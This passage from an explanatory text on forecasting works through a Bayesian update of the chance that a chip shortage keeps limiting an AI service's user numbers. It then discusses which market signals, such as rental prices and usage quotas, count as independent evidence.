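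The forecaster can then update the odds, as with the dialysis machine's early reorders. Suppose that in October a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a chip shortage will still limit an AI service in mid-2027. The service will have 20 million users if the shortage continues, and 30 million, everyone who wants it at its price, if the shortage ends. The average forecast is 22 million. Then chip rents fall by 10%. The forecaster thinks the chance of such a fall was 70% if the shortage is ending. If the shortage will continue, the chance was 20%, because a batch of new supply can lower rents for a while. The odds of a continuing shortage drop from 4 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 53%, and the average forecast rises to 24.7 million.

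The news changed the probability a lot but raised the forecast number of users by only 12%, because demand limits use to 30 million people. If 100 million people wanted the service, the same news would raise the average forecast from 36 million to about 57 million.

SpaceX's price cuts, SemiAnalysis's contract prices and other rental indexes reflect much of the same new supply, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Companies' usage quotas are more independent evidence. If chip rents keep falling in 2027 and companies raise their quotas, more capacity is probably reaching ordinary users. If rents fall but quotas stay low, the spare chips are probably too old, too scattered or in the wrong country to help. If rents fall, quotas rise and token use stops growing, the forecaster should lower the estimate of demand.
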